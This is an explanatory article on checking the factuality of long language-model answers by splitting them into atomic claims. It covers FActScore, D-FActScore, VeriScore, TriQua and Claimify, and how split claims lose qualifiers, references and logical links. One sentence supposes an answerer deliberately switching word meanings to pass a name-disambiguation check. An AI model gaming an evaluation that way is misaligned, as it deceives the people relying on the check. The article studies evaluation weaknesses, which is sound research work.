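# Lost context and unchecked links when answers are split into separate claims

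## What happens when an answer is split into claims, and what goes unchecked?

Language models such as ChatGPT write long answers that mix true statements with false ones. A common way to check such an answer is to split it into short statements, find evidence for each, judge each one separately, and report the share that hold up. Researchers call the first step decomposition. The short statements are called atomic claims because each carries one piece of information, and the share that hold up is the claim score. The answerer is the model or person that wrote the answer, and the checker is the model or person that judges the claims. The checker often knows less about the subject than the answerer.

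When an answer is checked claim by claim, every claim can pass while the answer still misleads its reader. A claim may omit a condition, a pronoun may be separated from the noun it refers to, or the conclusion may not follow from the facts before it. Even so, *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, "decompose-search-verify", as the dominant approach to measuring whether long answers are factual.

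### The procedure and its formula

The best-known version is FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) built to grade biographies written by language models. Its automated form has four steps.

1. A language model splits the biography into atomic claims. Whole sentences are too coarse a unit: a ChatGPT sentence of that time held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported pieces with unsupported ones.
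2. A search component fetches passages that bear on one claim from a knowledge source, in this case Wikipedia.
3. The checker receives those passages, the single claim and the question "True or False?". It does not see the rest of the biography.
4. A script averages the verdicts.

Write *y* for the answer, *A<sub>y</sub>* for the list of atomic claims in it, and *C* for the knowledge source. The score of one answer is then

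$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbf{1}(C \text{ supports } a)$$

where the term inside the sum equals 1 if *C* supports claim *a*, and 0 if it does not. An answer with 30 claims, 24 of which pass, scores 0.8. The FActScore of a model is the average of *f(y)* over all the prompts that it responds to, leaving out the ones where it declines to answer.

Min and colleagues make three assumptions in using the formula: there is no reasonable dispute about whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. They chose to check biographies against Wikipedia because that pairing meets the assumptions fairly well. When human annotators applied the measure to biographies of 183 people, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search engine PerplexityAI 71.5%.

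The procedure is still current, although those models are long out of date. *OpenFActScore* (2025) restates the same steps and the same three assumptions. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) describes a pipeline in which gpt-5.1 splits medical conclusions into atomic facts. Further steps restore missing context, rewrite incomplete facts, and remove facts that are redundant or that a smaller model classifies as irrelevant to the question.

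### Why people split answers at all

Splitting is most appealing when the checker is weak, because judging whether a Wikipedia paragraph supports one short sentence takes much less expertise than judging a page of medical advice. Min and colleagues used a checker with only 7 billion parameters, small even in 2023, and combined it with retrieval and a second statistical test. Its average score came within 1.4 percentage points of the human score for InstructGPT and within 0.4 for ChatGPT, but differed by 9.9 for PerplexityAI. Averages make a checker look somewhat more accurate than it is, since wrong passes and wrong failures cancel out, and this one was less reliable on individual claims. It was still far cheaper than human checking, which cost about $4 per biography because each biography contained 26 to 41 facts.

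Small yes-or-no tasks also suit larger models. Chen and colleagues note that model judges score flat, binary checks far more consistently than richly structured criteria.

A short claim also makes a better search query than a paragraph, so each claim can have its own evidence. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*. They split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 sub-claims. Annotators marked the passages relevant to each sub-claim, and the model Qwen3-14B then judged the original rumours. Splitting helped when each sub-claim came with its own matched passages and a reliable label. When the researchers repeated the full set of evidence after every sub-claim, splitting did not help and often made the verdicts worse.

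Checking each claim separately also shows readers which part of an answer is false, whereas a verdict of "partly true" on the whole answer leaves them to find it themselves.

It is much less certain that splitting makes the final verdict more accurate. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, note that some studies report gains and others losses. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) also notes that the gains are inconsistent across input lengths and checker strengths. In the experiments in *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting barely changed GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed effects on specialised checkers, at two to four times the cost. The stronger reasons for splitting are therefore that it makes checking feasible for a modest checker and records where an answer failed.

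### The assumption in the sum

The formula uses the answer *y* only through the list of claims *A<sub>y</sub>*, so two answers that yield the same list get the same score, even if the conclusion drawn from those claims is sensible in one answer and absurd in the other. A stricter rule for combining verdicts does not change this. In the *MiniCheck* experiments, a text passed only if all of its atomic facts passed, so the overall verdict still depended only on the separate verdicts.

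The procedure therefore also assumes that if each claim is factual, their combination is factual, as Chiang and Lee (2024) spell out in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*. They also found that this assumption can fail in practice. The model Llama-2-13b-chat wrote a biography of a "Dick Hanley" who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. No such man existed; the birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to an American football figure of the same name. The biography still scores 100% because Wikipedia supports each claim separately.

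Nobody seems to have stated when the assumption would be safe. In *SoK*, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 121 works on formal methods for fact-checking. They found no accepted criterion for when splitting a claim into atoms preserves its truth, and no framework for combining guarantees about single components into a guarantee about the final verdict. They note that such work may exist outside their collection.

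### An invented example

The following answer is invented, as are the drug and the trial. Suppose that a user has asked about a new migraine drug for their father, and a model replies:

> In a 12-week trial of adults under 65, the new drug cut migraine days by four a month. The maker's earlier drug had been withdrawn for liver damage. It was approved in 2024. Your 70-year-old father can therefore take it for years.

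A splitter might produce the first five claims below and leave out the final sentence.

| Claim | How it could pass | What the split left behind |
|---|---|---|
| The new drug cut migraine days by four a month. | The trial report gives that figure. | The 12 weeks and the age limit |
| The trial lasted 12 weeks. | The trial report confirms it. | The contrast with "for years" |
| The trial enrolled adults under 65. | The trial report confirms it. | The contrast with a man of 70 |
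| The maker's earlier drug had been withdrawn for liver damage. | A regulator's notice records the withdrawal. | Which maker, and whether the new drug carries the same risk |
| It was approved in 2024. | Some drug in the search results gained approval that year. | What "it" stands for |
| (Your 70-year-old father can therefore take it for years.) | The checker never receives it. | The advice, and the step that leads to it |

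Five claims out of five pass, so the claim score is 100%.

The fifth claim no longer shows what "it" refers to. Readers of the full answer will probably take "it" to mean the new drug, although the earlier drug is the last one mentioned. Suppose the 2024 approval was for the earlier drug and no regulator has yet cleared the new one. The claim still passes, and the user comes away believing the new drug is on the market.

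The first claim has lost its qualifiers (the conditions, dates, places and hedges that limit what a statement asserts). It presents the trial's finding about younger adults over 12 weeks as a general fact about the drug. The splitter kept the limits as claims two and three, but separated them from the result they limit. Nothing in claim one would lead a checker that reads it alone to consider age.

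Losing a qualifier can also lead a checker to mark a true statement as false. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) give the example of a John Smith who, on a podcast about electric vehicles, supports government regulations. If the claim is shortened to "John Smith supports government regulations", a checker may find evidence that he opposes them in healthcare and reject it.

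Both losses happen inside individual claims, and a good splitter can keep them rare. *VetScore* (2026), which covers answers to veterinary questions, includes a manual inspection of 120 text segments and the claims drawn from them. Eleven segments (9%) had problems: five slight shifts of meaning, three incomplete splits, two unresolved references and one uninformative claim. Correcting the faulty splits changed their scores by 0.07 on average, or by 0.006 averaged over all 120 segments. But the inspection only compared each segment with its own claims, so it could not show whether an answer's conclusion followed from its facts.

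In the example, the word "therefore" expresses that relation. A linking claim is an assertion, stated or implied, about how other claims relate. This one combines three: that a result in people under 65 carries over to a man of 70, that 12 weeks of data can justify years of use, and that liver damage from the maker's earlier drug is no reason for caution. None of them appears in the table as a claim, because no sentence in the answer states them.

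Repairing the other claims would not make the advice any better founded. A splitter could write "In a 12-week trial of adults under 65, the new drug cut migraine days by four a month" in one claim and replace "it" with the drug's name in another. Both would then be molecular facts, which are claims with just enough context to stand alone, and all five claims could be accurate and clear.

Min and colleagues report that some of the facts annotators set aside as irrelevant in the first FActScore data depended on unsupported earlier facts in the same biography. They also warn that FActScore may not suit nuanced human writing that contains "intentional or implicit deception". Claims can be linked by order as well as by inference. Chen and colleagues point to answers that describe a process, where giving the steps out of order is an error even if each step is correct.

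Checking whether the conclusion follows logically would expose the gap in the migraine answer, but it would not catch every misleading text. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* that a conclusion can follow logically from true premises and still lead people to infer things the premises do not support.

### How the advice escapes

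The last sentence of the example is the one the family might act on, and several systems would discard it before any checking began.

Metropolitansky and Larson built a claim extractor called Claimify, which first decides whether a sentence contains anything verifiable and drops recommendations at that stage. Their guidelines for human annotators are similar. Advice, speculation and interpretation (such as a sentence that starts "This implies") do not count as verifiable, and a high-level conclusion to the preceding sentences usually contains no factual claim. One sample sentence starts with "Therefore" and argues that industry events can win attention for new ventures, as Jane's experience at a networking club demonstrates. The only claim kept from it is that Jane had an experience at the club. Treated the same way, the advice about the father would be reduced to the statement that he is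 70, or to nothing.

This is reasonable, because a checker cannot look up an opinion or a suggestion. If such sentences counted as unsupported claims, an answerer would lose marks for giving any advice. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) excludes advice for similar reasons.

Splitters can leave out a large share of an answer. Metropolitansky and Larson ran several splitters, all using gpt-4o, on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. Claimify drew claims from 58% of the sentences, VeriScore from 40%, and SAFE, an older splitter that tries to extract everything, from 99%. Human annotators found a factual claim in 63%. Much of what Claimify left out was harmless, such as lines that introduce a list, but some was factual material too ambiguous to interpret. Readers can't tell from a claim score how much of the answer it covers.

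Advice may be only a small part of the text. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, sorted 2,907 sentences from Chinese answers into facts, opinions, instructions and others, and split only the 2,484 facts into claims. Only 64 sentences were instructions. The "other" group included sentences that connect the context, so some of the links were excluded along with the advice.

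Keeping the advice on the list would be a limited improvement. The checker might search for "a 70-year-old can take the drug for years", find a leaflet that recommends the drug for adults, and pass the claim. Or it might find nothing and fail the claim, which would lower the score from 100% to 83% (five out of six). Every claim has equal weight, so a wrong approval year would lower it by the same amount.

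## What goes wrong when a claim no longer says whom or what it is about?

In the migraine example, replacing "it" with the drug's name would repair the claim "It was approved in 2024". But a name is not enough when several people or things share it. The claim then looks complete, although the name's referent (the person, thing or event it stands for) is still unclear.

A splitter has no obvious reason to repair the claim "Dick Hanley died on December 16, 1970". The search component finds the page of a man with that name who died on that day, and the checker passes the claim. But the claim is true in a biography of Dick Hanley the American football figure and false in one of Dick Hanley the swimmer. A checker that receives only the sentence has to give the same verdict in both cases, as Chiang and Lee point out. Searching Wikipedia does not help, because FActScore accepts support from any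 page.

The biography that Llama-2-13b-chat wrote combines the two men:

| Claim | Swimmer's page | Football figure's page | Any page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dick Hanley was born in 1936. | Supports it | Does not support it | Supports it |
| Dick Hanley died on December 16, 1970. | Does not support it | Supports it | Supports it |

A checker that had to choose one of the men would reject one of the claims. FActScore uses the last column, so it passes both. Readers will also conclude that Hanley died at about 34, which neither page supports.

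### Biographies of people who share a name

To see how often models do this, Chiang and Lee built AmbigBio, a set of 500 names drawn at random from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles that share a title. Each name belongs to an average of 4.6 entities. For each name, they retrieved five 100-word passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and asked models to write a biography using only those passages. The passages covered an average of about 2.2 people with the name. The passage titles included labels such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", which helped the models somewhat in telling people apart.

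Some of the biographies covered several people and made that clear. One describes Joseph F. Smith, a president of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, and then a separate Joseph F. Smith who was a politician from Pennsylvania. Other biographies merged several people into one. A biography of John Hemming presents three men of that name as one: a historian and explorer born in 1935, a second man who attended Clapham Grammar School, and a third who has a physics degree from Oxford. Wikipedia supports every claim, so the FActScore is 100%. The score falls to 71% when all the claims have to fit the same man.

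### How D-FActScore works

The lower figure comes from D-FActScore (short for Disambig-FActScore), Chiang and Lee's revision of the formula. It makes two changes.

1. Before checking anything, an annotator or a model goes back to the paragraph and sorts the claims into groups. Two claims belong together if a reader with no outside knowledge might think that they concern the same individual. What matters is how the paragraph reads, so all the claims about Dick Hanley form one group, even though two real men lie behind them.
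2. Each group is then matched to a single entity in the knowledge source, and the checker may use only the information about that entity.

Write *A<sub>y,1</sub>*, …, *A<sub>y,N</sub>* for the groups, and *C<sub>i</sub>\** for the part of the source about the entity matched to group *i*. The score is

$$\text{D-FS}(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\sum_{a \in A_{y,i}} \mathbf{1}(C_i^{*} \text{ supports } a)$$

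The automatic version picks the entity *e<sub>i</sub>\** whose page supports the largest share of the group:

$$e_i^{*} = \arg\max_{e}\;\frac{1}{|A_{y,i}|}\sum_{a \in A_{y,i}} \mathbf{1}(e \text{ supports } a)$$

Trying every entity in Wikipedia would take too long, so the search covers only the people who appear in the five retrieved passages.

An answer's D-FActScore can't exceed its FActScore if the checker judges correctly, because one person's page is only part of Wikipedia. A biography that doesn't mix up different people gets the same score on both measures, as the Joseph F. Smith text does with 87%.

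However, the penalty for mixing people up is limited. If a paragraph merges *k* people and every claim is true of at least one of them, the best-matching page will support at least 1/*k* of the claims. The score also doesn't reflect how much harm an error does. A biography with 30 claims would still score 97% if its only error were a criminal conviction that belongs to a namesake.

### The gap between the two scores

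Three freelancers with fact-checking experience annotated 300 of the biographies, which contained about 21 claims each. Ignoring anything they already knew, they first counted the people a reader would see in the text. Then they matched each person to a Wikipedia page and checked the claims against that page. For the ordinary FActScore, they accepted support from any page.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Gap (points) | Individuals a reader would see | Real people involved |
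|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-0301) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 6.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 16.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9% | 83.2% | 8.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Llama scores higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee found that Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which keeps individual claims accurate, while Tulu copied less and was better at distinguishing between different people.

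The exact size of the gap is uncertain. Two annotators labelled the same text for only ten biographies per model, and they agreed on just 74% of the claims for Llama. They agreed much more often (90% to 100%) on how many people a biography seemed to describe. Those counts also suggest that Llama mixed people up, because its biographies seemed on average to describe one person but drew on facts about 1.7 people.

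In an automatic version, GPT-3.5 did the splitting and grouping and ChatGPT did the checking. Its counts of individuals were close to the annotators', but it was too lenient on the claims. On the same Llama biographies it found a gap of 8.9 points, little more than half the gap the annotators found. Chiang and Lee then ran it on all 500 names and added two models. The gap was 1.5 points for ChatGPT, 2.3 for Vicuna-7b and 5.7 for Tulu. Llama-2-70b-chat, at 8.4, did hardly any better than the much smaller Llama-2-13b-chat, at 8.6.

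Citations would not solve the problem either. Citation recall, a common measure, is the share of sentences whose cited sources support them. A biography could cite the swimmer's page for the birth and the football figure's page for the death and still get a perfect score.

### What grouping cannot repair

D-FActScore catches biographies that combine facts about different people, but a biography entirely about the wrong person can still score 100%. The prompts in AmbigBio gave only a name, so no particular person was the right one. When a model wrote about just one of the people with that name, it chose the one with the most-viewed Wikipedia page only 45% to 55% of the time. A user with someone specific in mind could easily get a biography of somebody else.

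Catching that error requires knowing whom the user meant. Li and Shi (2026) supply this information in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, which tests 36 models on their recall of facts about 4,685 people and things. Each question gives a role and field along with the name, and the judge also sees a reference answer that identifies the person. A fact about a namesake gets no credit, but neither does a refusal, so the headline score does not show how often models confuse people.

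Matching a group of claims to one entity also requires a source that is already sorted by entity, as Wikipedia is with its separate pages for people. The open web isn't sorted this way. Chiang and Lee give the example of a doctoral student with no Wikipedia article, where the checker would first have to work out which LinkedIn profile and publication pages belong to the same person.

That sorting is hard even for fairly recent models. In *Cross-Source Reasoning-based Correction for Author Name Disambiguation* (2026), models sorted about 5,000 papers from 50 author profiles. The best model, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, reached an AUC of 76 and DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 67, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

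Sorting can also go wrong when the names differ. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) records a false merge of GSettings, the interface Linux programs use to read and save settings, with dconf, the software that usually stores them.

Other claims stay vague even after the checker knows whom they concern. One of Chiang and Lee's own examples splits a text about Gavin Hamilton, an 18th-century painter who lived in Rome, into claims that include "He was known for his role" and "The hunt for antiquities was in the area". After grouping, the checker can tell that the first is about the painter, but not which role it means. The second doesn't mention him, and "the area" is no longer linked to Rome.

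Verbs can be ambiguous in the same way. "Hamilton left the club in 1990" might mean that he stopped playing or that he resigned as coach, and a page about the right Hamilton could support one reading and contradict the other. An answerer that deliberately switched between such meanings could pass a check designed to tell apart people with the same name. An alternative is to write the missing detail into each claim. Researchers have done this with molecular facts on the same kind of biography.

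D-FActScore does not check how claims are joined, either. Chiang and Lee acknowledge that two true facts connected by a false "because" would still pass.

### Do newer models still merge people?

All five of Chiang and Lee's models are now obsolete, but other work from that time found the same weakness. *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) gave models documents about different subjects that share a name, such as several people called Michael Jordan, and the models often merged the subjects or gave ambiguous answers.

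The error has also reached the public. In 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after its leaders read a false claim online that he had been convicted of sexual assault and internet luring. Google's AI-generated search summary had mixed his biography with another man's, according to The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025). MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million and dropped the case in July 2026, as Powless (2026) reported in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*. The two men shared only a last name, so a checker might have rejected a claim about "Ashley MacIsaac" and passed the same claim about "MacIsaac".

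One incident is little evidence of how common such errors are, but *PolitNuggets* (Zhu, 2026) gives a rough upper limit for one task. Search agents based on Grok-4-Fast, Gemini-2.5-Flash and two Qwen-3 models compiled biographies of 400 politicians, and gpt-5-mini checked each fact separately against passages the agents had collected. This method could accept a false fact if the passage was about someone else with the same name. But when Zhu checked 2,243 of the accepted facts with a separate search engine, only 82 (3.7%) were wrong for any reason. Confused identities can therefore have affected only a small share of the accepted facts, unless the second search made the same mistake.

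Newer models seem to do much better when they have more information than just a name. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) tests whether models can tell which names in historical sources from the Mongol world refer to the same person. When they saw only the names, every generative model got all seven items wrong in a set chosen because similar names pointed to the wrong answer. With evidence from the sources, the models got 88% to 100% right on a broader set of 98 items that compared names across languages.

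In the most recent study, *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents that act on customer records requests such as cancelling a named person's reservation when two reservations matched. In one version, the search displayed one reservation and reported that there were two. Of 36 earlier agents, 23 went ahead in more than half of their runs. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra always opened the second record and never went ahead. But when the search returned one record and gave no sign of another, these three went ahead in 93% to 100% of runs.

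The researchers also added a second customer with the same name and zip code to a simulated shop. When the lookup returned the wrong customer first, 13 earlier agents changed that customer's account in about a quarter of conversations. Two of the newest models still did so in about a fifth.

Zhao and colleagues prove that a better model alone can't fix this. If everything the agent can read looks the same whether one record matches or two, the agent must act without asking just as often in one case as in the other. The same reasoning applies to a checker that receives the claim about Dick Hanley's death and a single page about the football figure. However capable the checker is, nothing it receives suggests that there is another Dick Hanley.

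The checker therefore needs to see the other candidates, or someone has to settle the identity before the search begins. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026), a large knowledge base built from a language model's answers, gives the model the statement each new name came from and descriptions of the closest existing entries. The model can then match the name to one of them, create a new entry or abstain. *mimeo* (2026), a tool that compiles an expert's public work for use by AI agents, settles the identity first. It runs one web search to check whether the name is ambiguous. If it is, the user has to choose a person, and the program stops if no user is present.

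## What is lost when dates, conditions and hedges drop out of a claim?

When the splitter drops a qualifier from a claim, a checker can judge the wrong statement even if it knows exactly who or what the claim is about. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." If the splitter removes both qualifiers, the year and the exclusion, the checker receives only "France has a population of 64.5 million".

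Dropping the year makes the claim vaguer, and it could pass because a source gives that figure for some other year. If the exclusion is dropped, the claim covers all of France, which makes it false if the original is true. A checker that finds the higher total for the whole country will reject it, even though the answer was right.

Dropping a condition can also change a statement's meaning. Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025), in *MedScore*, gave GPT-4o-mini the FActScore splitting prompt and a sentence of medical advice. The sentence said that if the tests are rare or uncommon, "they" may recommend a specialist who knows the tests better. The resulting claims included "The tests are rare", "The tests are uncommon" and "They may recommend that you see a specialist". The original sentence didn't assert the first two, and the third now applies to every patient.

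Limiting each claim to one piece of information makes these losses more likely. The annotation guidelines in *FactEHR* (2024), a dataset of clinical notes, use the example of a scan report saying that fluid around the left lung has increased since the last scan. A list of facts that mentions the fluid but not the increase counts as incomplete. But a single fact that gives both the side and the increase does not count as atomic, because it contains more than one piece of information.

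### Keeping the qualifiers inside the claim

VeriScore, the 2024 method from Song and colleagues, doesn't require claims to be strictly atomic. Each claim describes one event or state "with all necessary modifiers", such as times, places and relative clauses. The splitter looks for these modifiers in up to three sentences before the one it is working on and one after it. Song and colleagues argue that some statements can't be split at all without losing their point, such as the statement that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct rather than political disagreements.

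A VeriScore claim passes only if the evidence supports every part of it. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" combines the founding, the year and the place. If only the year is wrong, the whole claim fails, and the answer's score drops as much as it would if Huang had no connection to NVIDIA.

The final score also takes account of how much an answer contains. Let *S* be the number of supported claims, |*C*| the number of all claims, and *K* the median number of claims per answer for that type of task. Then

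$$P = \frac{S}{|C|}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

An answer with 15 supported claims out of 20 has *P* = 0.75. If *K* is 30, *R<sub>K</sub>* = 0.5 and the score is 0.6. A model's VeriScore is the average over its answers.

Far more of these claims fail for lack of evidence than because evidence contradicts them. Human annotators compared 320 claims with Google results and found 55% supported. Only nine claims were contradicted. For another 128, at least one part had no evidence either way, and seven had conflicting evidence. VeriScore counts all three groups as unsupported. The prompts in *When Verification Fails* (2026) describe both a "closed-world" assumption, under which an unsupported part is enough to reject a claim, and an "open-world" assumption, under which missing evidence alone is not enough.

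Long claims can also be accepted too easily. In an error analysis, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that a model often accepted claims with several parts when the evidence supported only some of those parts. A wrong qualifier may therefore go undetected in a mostly correct claim.

Removing an attribution from a claim changes what counts as evidence for it. A press release is enough to show that a company said its drug is safe, but not that the drug is safe. The system in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) searches each claim for words such as "announced" or "according to". If the checker has reached a firm verdict on a claim with such words, another model call tests whether the evidence shows who spoke, what they said and when. This safeguard can't help if the splitter has already removed the attribution.

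### Scoring the qualifiers separately

TriQua, which Liu and colleagues introduced in August 2026, tries to keep the qualifiers without making the whole claim depend on each of them. It builds on triples, which consist of a subject, a relation and an object. A simple fact is one triple. A complex fact is a base triple with *m* qualifiers, each with a label *q<sub>i</sub>* and a value *v<sub>i</sub>*:

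$$\big((\text{subject},\ \text{relation},\ \text{object}),\ \{(q_i, v_i)\}_{i=1}^{m}\big)$$

The search query includes the qualifiers, and the checker sees them together with the base triple. If it does not find the fact supported, it also marks the words that are wrong. The base triple and each qualifier count as one unit apiece, and any unit that contains the marked words counts as unsupported. The score is

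$$\text{TriQuaScore} = \frac{\text{supported units}}{\text{all units}}$$

with repeated units counted once. For instance, if two facts about Ronaldo's trophies both carry the qualifier that he played for Corinthians, that qualifier adds only one unit.

RefChecker, an earlier system, uses triples without qualifiers. The table compares how the three systems represent the France sentence. The scores in the last two columns follow from the systems' rules, assuming the checker identifies exactly which detail is wrong.

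| System | Representation | Only the year is wrong | Only the figure is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | Three triples: France has 64.5 million people; that population dates from 2026; that population excludes overseas departments | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| VeriScore | One sentence with both qualifiers | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| TriQua | One base triple with two qualifiers | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

RefChecker's first triple is again the bare claim, so it carries the same risk of a wrong verdict. TriQua avoids that risk but can score an answer too high. If the population figure is wrong, the answer still gets credit for the year and the exclusion, even though they qualify a false number.

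Liu and colleagues compared the systems on 157 ChatGPT biographies from the FActScore data, using each of five open-weight models. TriQua's scores were closest to the human scores with every model. They differed by about 8 points out of 100 on average, compared with 9 for VeriScore and between 8.5 and 10 for RefChecker. TriQua also beat VeriScore with every model on two measures of correlation with the human scores. But RefChecker ranked the biographies as well as TriQua did, with a higher rank correlation for three of the five models.

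Most of TriQua's advantage seems to come from how it counts. When Liu and colleagues scored each fact as a whole, qualifiers included, TriQua's average error rose to between 9 and 10 points, which was worse than VeriScore's with all five models. The human scores are shares of atomic facts, so this test favours methods that count in small units. It is weaker evidence on whether partial credit is fairer to the reader.

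A second test assessed the quality of claims extracted from 200 GPT-4 answers on varied topics. According to a Qwen3.5 judge, the source text supported 98.5% of TriQua's facts, 97.0% of VeriScore's and 92.9% of RefChecker's. VeriScore's claims were most often understandable on their own (98.0%, against 95.4% for TriQua), but VeriScore sometimes added details that were not in the source. TriQua attached at least one qualifier to 39% of the facts from these answers and to 44% of those from the biographies.

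### Does the missing context change the verdict?

Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's claim extractor, has a separate step for ambiguous sentences. Some of the ambiguity comes from grammar rather than from names or pronouns. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" might mean that AI advanced both fields at each company, or only one field at each.

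Claimify has a model decide whether readers would probably agree on one meaning of a sentence, given the question and the surrounding text. They probably would if the context says that Company A builds solar panels and Company B reduces water use on farms, but not if it only calls both companies "environmental pioneers". If the model decides that readers would not agree, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts. VeriScore and TriQua have no such step, so Claimify risks fewer misreadings but leaves more of the answer unchecked.

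Metropolitansky and Larson also propose a test for missing context. They argue that people find it hard to judge whether a claim has "enough" context, so the test checks whether adding the missing context changes the outcome.

1. A model takes a claim *C* and writes *C*<sub>max</sub>, a version with as much of the missing context as possible. If nothing is missing, the test ends there.
2. A search component gathers evidence for each version separately.
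3. The checker judges each version on its own evidence. If *C* passes, the checker also judges whether the evidence for *C* supports *C*<sub>max</sub>.

They ran it with two search engines, on claims that four extractors (Claimify, VeriScore, SAFE and a method called DnD) had drawn from their set of Copilot answers. Three of the possible outcomes are harmful:

| Short claim *C* | Full claim *C*<sub>max</sub> | Share of claims |
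|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | 6.5% to 8.2% |
| Fails | Passes | 4.4% to 5.9% |
| Passes | Passes, but the evidence for *C* does not support it | 7.0% to 9.8% |

Adding the context changed the verdict for roughly one claim in eight. With every extractor and both search engines, the short version wrongly passed more often than it wrongly failed, assuming the verdict on the full version is correct. That is a large assumption because longer claims have more parts that need evidence, so some of their failures may reflect a poor search. Two separate searches can also produce different verdicts by chance.

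In the third outcome, the verdict is right for the wrong reason. A sentence describes Miller as the architect of Trump's immigration policies, and the splitter shortens it to "Miller has been described as an architect". The search then finds a John Miller who designs buildings.

Claimify had the fewest harmful outcomes, but the margin was small. With Google Search, 80.6% of its claims had none, compared with about 78% for the other three methods.

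The test also misses many dropped conditions, because it requires *C*<sub>max</sub> to imply *C*. That requirement is met when *C* is just a vaguer version of *C*<sub>max</sub>. If John Smith supported regulations on a podcast about electric vehicles, he supported regulations. But "if the tests are rare, see a specialist" does not imply "see a specialist". Metropolitansky and Larson's other test, which checks whether the source text implies each claim, should catch that error. Claimify and VeriScore both scored 99% on it, SAFE 97% and DnD 89%.

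### Dropped conditions in medicine and law

Medical advice depends heavily on conditions, and the FActScore prompt was written for biographies. Huang and colleagues had two annotators label the claims that different splitters drew from three chatbot answers to patients' questions. Of the 75 claims from the FActScore prompt, 17 had lost a condition or modifier, which distorted their meaning. Their own splitter, MedScore, which uses medical examples and the surrounding text, produced 4 such claims out of 39, and VeriScore produced none out of 10. Three answers are too few to estimate these rates reliably.

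When all 300 answers were checked against the same medical literature, they scored 45% when split with the FActScore prompt, 63% with MedScore and 65% with VeriScore, though VeriScore's figure leaves out 44 answers from which it extracted no claims. Lost conditions explain only part of the gap, because the FActScore prompt also produced many claims that no source could confirm, such as "I spoke to your doctor". Huang and colleagues also found that very general claims sometimes passed wrongly because they resembled so many documents.

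In *MedSNIP*, Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of keeping related clauses together. Annotators grouped 5,755 atomic claims from 276 medical answers into 2,524 "snippets", so that a lab value stayed with its reference range and a recommendation with its condition. GPT-5.4 then judged the atomic claims and the snippets without seeing the rest of the answer.

The researchers measured how well the checker identified false statements with an F1 score, which falls when the checker misses false statements or rejects true ones. For chains of causes or conditions, F1 rose from 0.304 with atomic claims to 0.387 with snippets. Clearer wording explained about a quarter of that gain, and grouping explained the rest. Even with snippets, the checker still made many mistakes on these chains.

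Grouping claims didn't always help weaker checkers. When a model did the grouping instead of people, Llama-3.3-70B's F1 score fell from 0.316 to as low as 0.235. Grouping can also hide an isolated false claim among true ones, so the annotators kept such claims separate.

Annotators labelled whether each snippet was true in general and whether it was true for the patient in question. The two labels differed for 124 snippets (4.9%), mostly in answers about detailed patient cases. In the migraine example, the trial result would be true in general but might not hold for a man of 70. Annotators agreed only moderately on the patient label, which suggests this judgement is hard for people too.

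In law, the evidence consists of examples rather than counts. *LegalHalluLens* (2026) describes a contract under which a supplier "shall" cover the buyer's losses from claims over products made before a certain date, except as another section provides. A checker has to preserve the duty, the exception, the scope and the date. Without the exception, the supplier appears to owe more than it agreed to, and changing "shall" to "may" removes the duty.

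In *Metamodel-Guided Model Generation with Layered Constraints* (2025), expert reviewers rejected an answer that lacked the necessary conditions, although it had passed an automated check. The question concerned a French consumer who had bought furniture online from a Dutch trader and accepted a clause choosing the courts of Amsterdam. The answer concluded that those courts had jurisdiction simply because of a domicile in the Netherlands. The experts conditionally accepted another answer that made the conclusion depend on the consumer rules and on the requirements for such clauses. The automated check did not split answers into claims, but a claim-by-claim check could miss the same omission.

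### Assumptions built into a question

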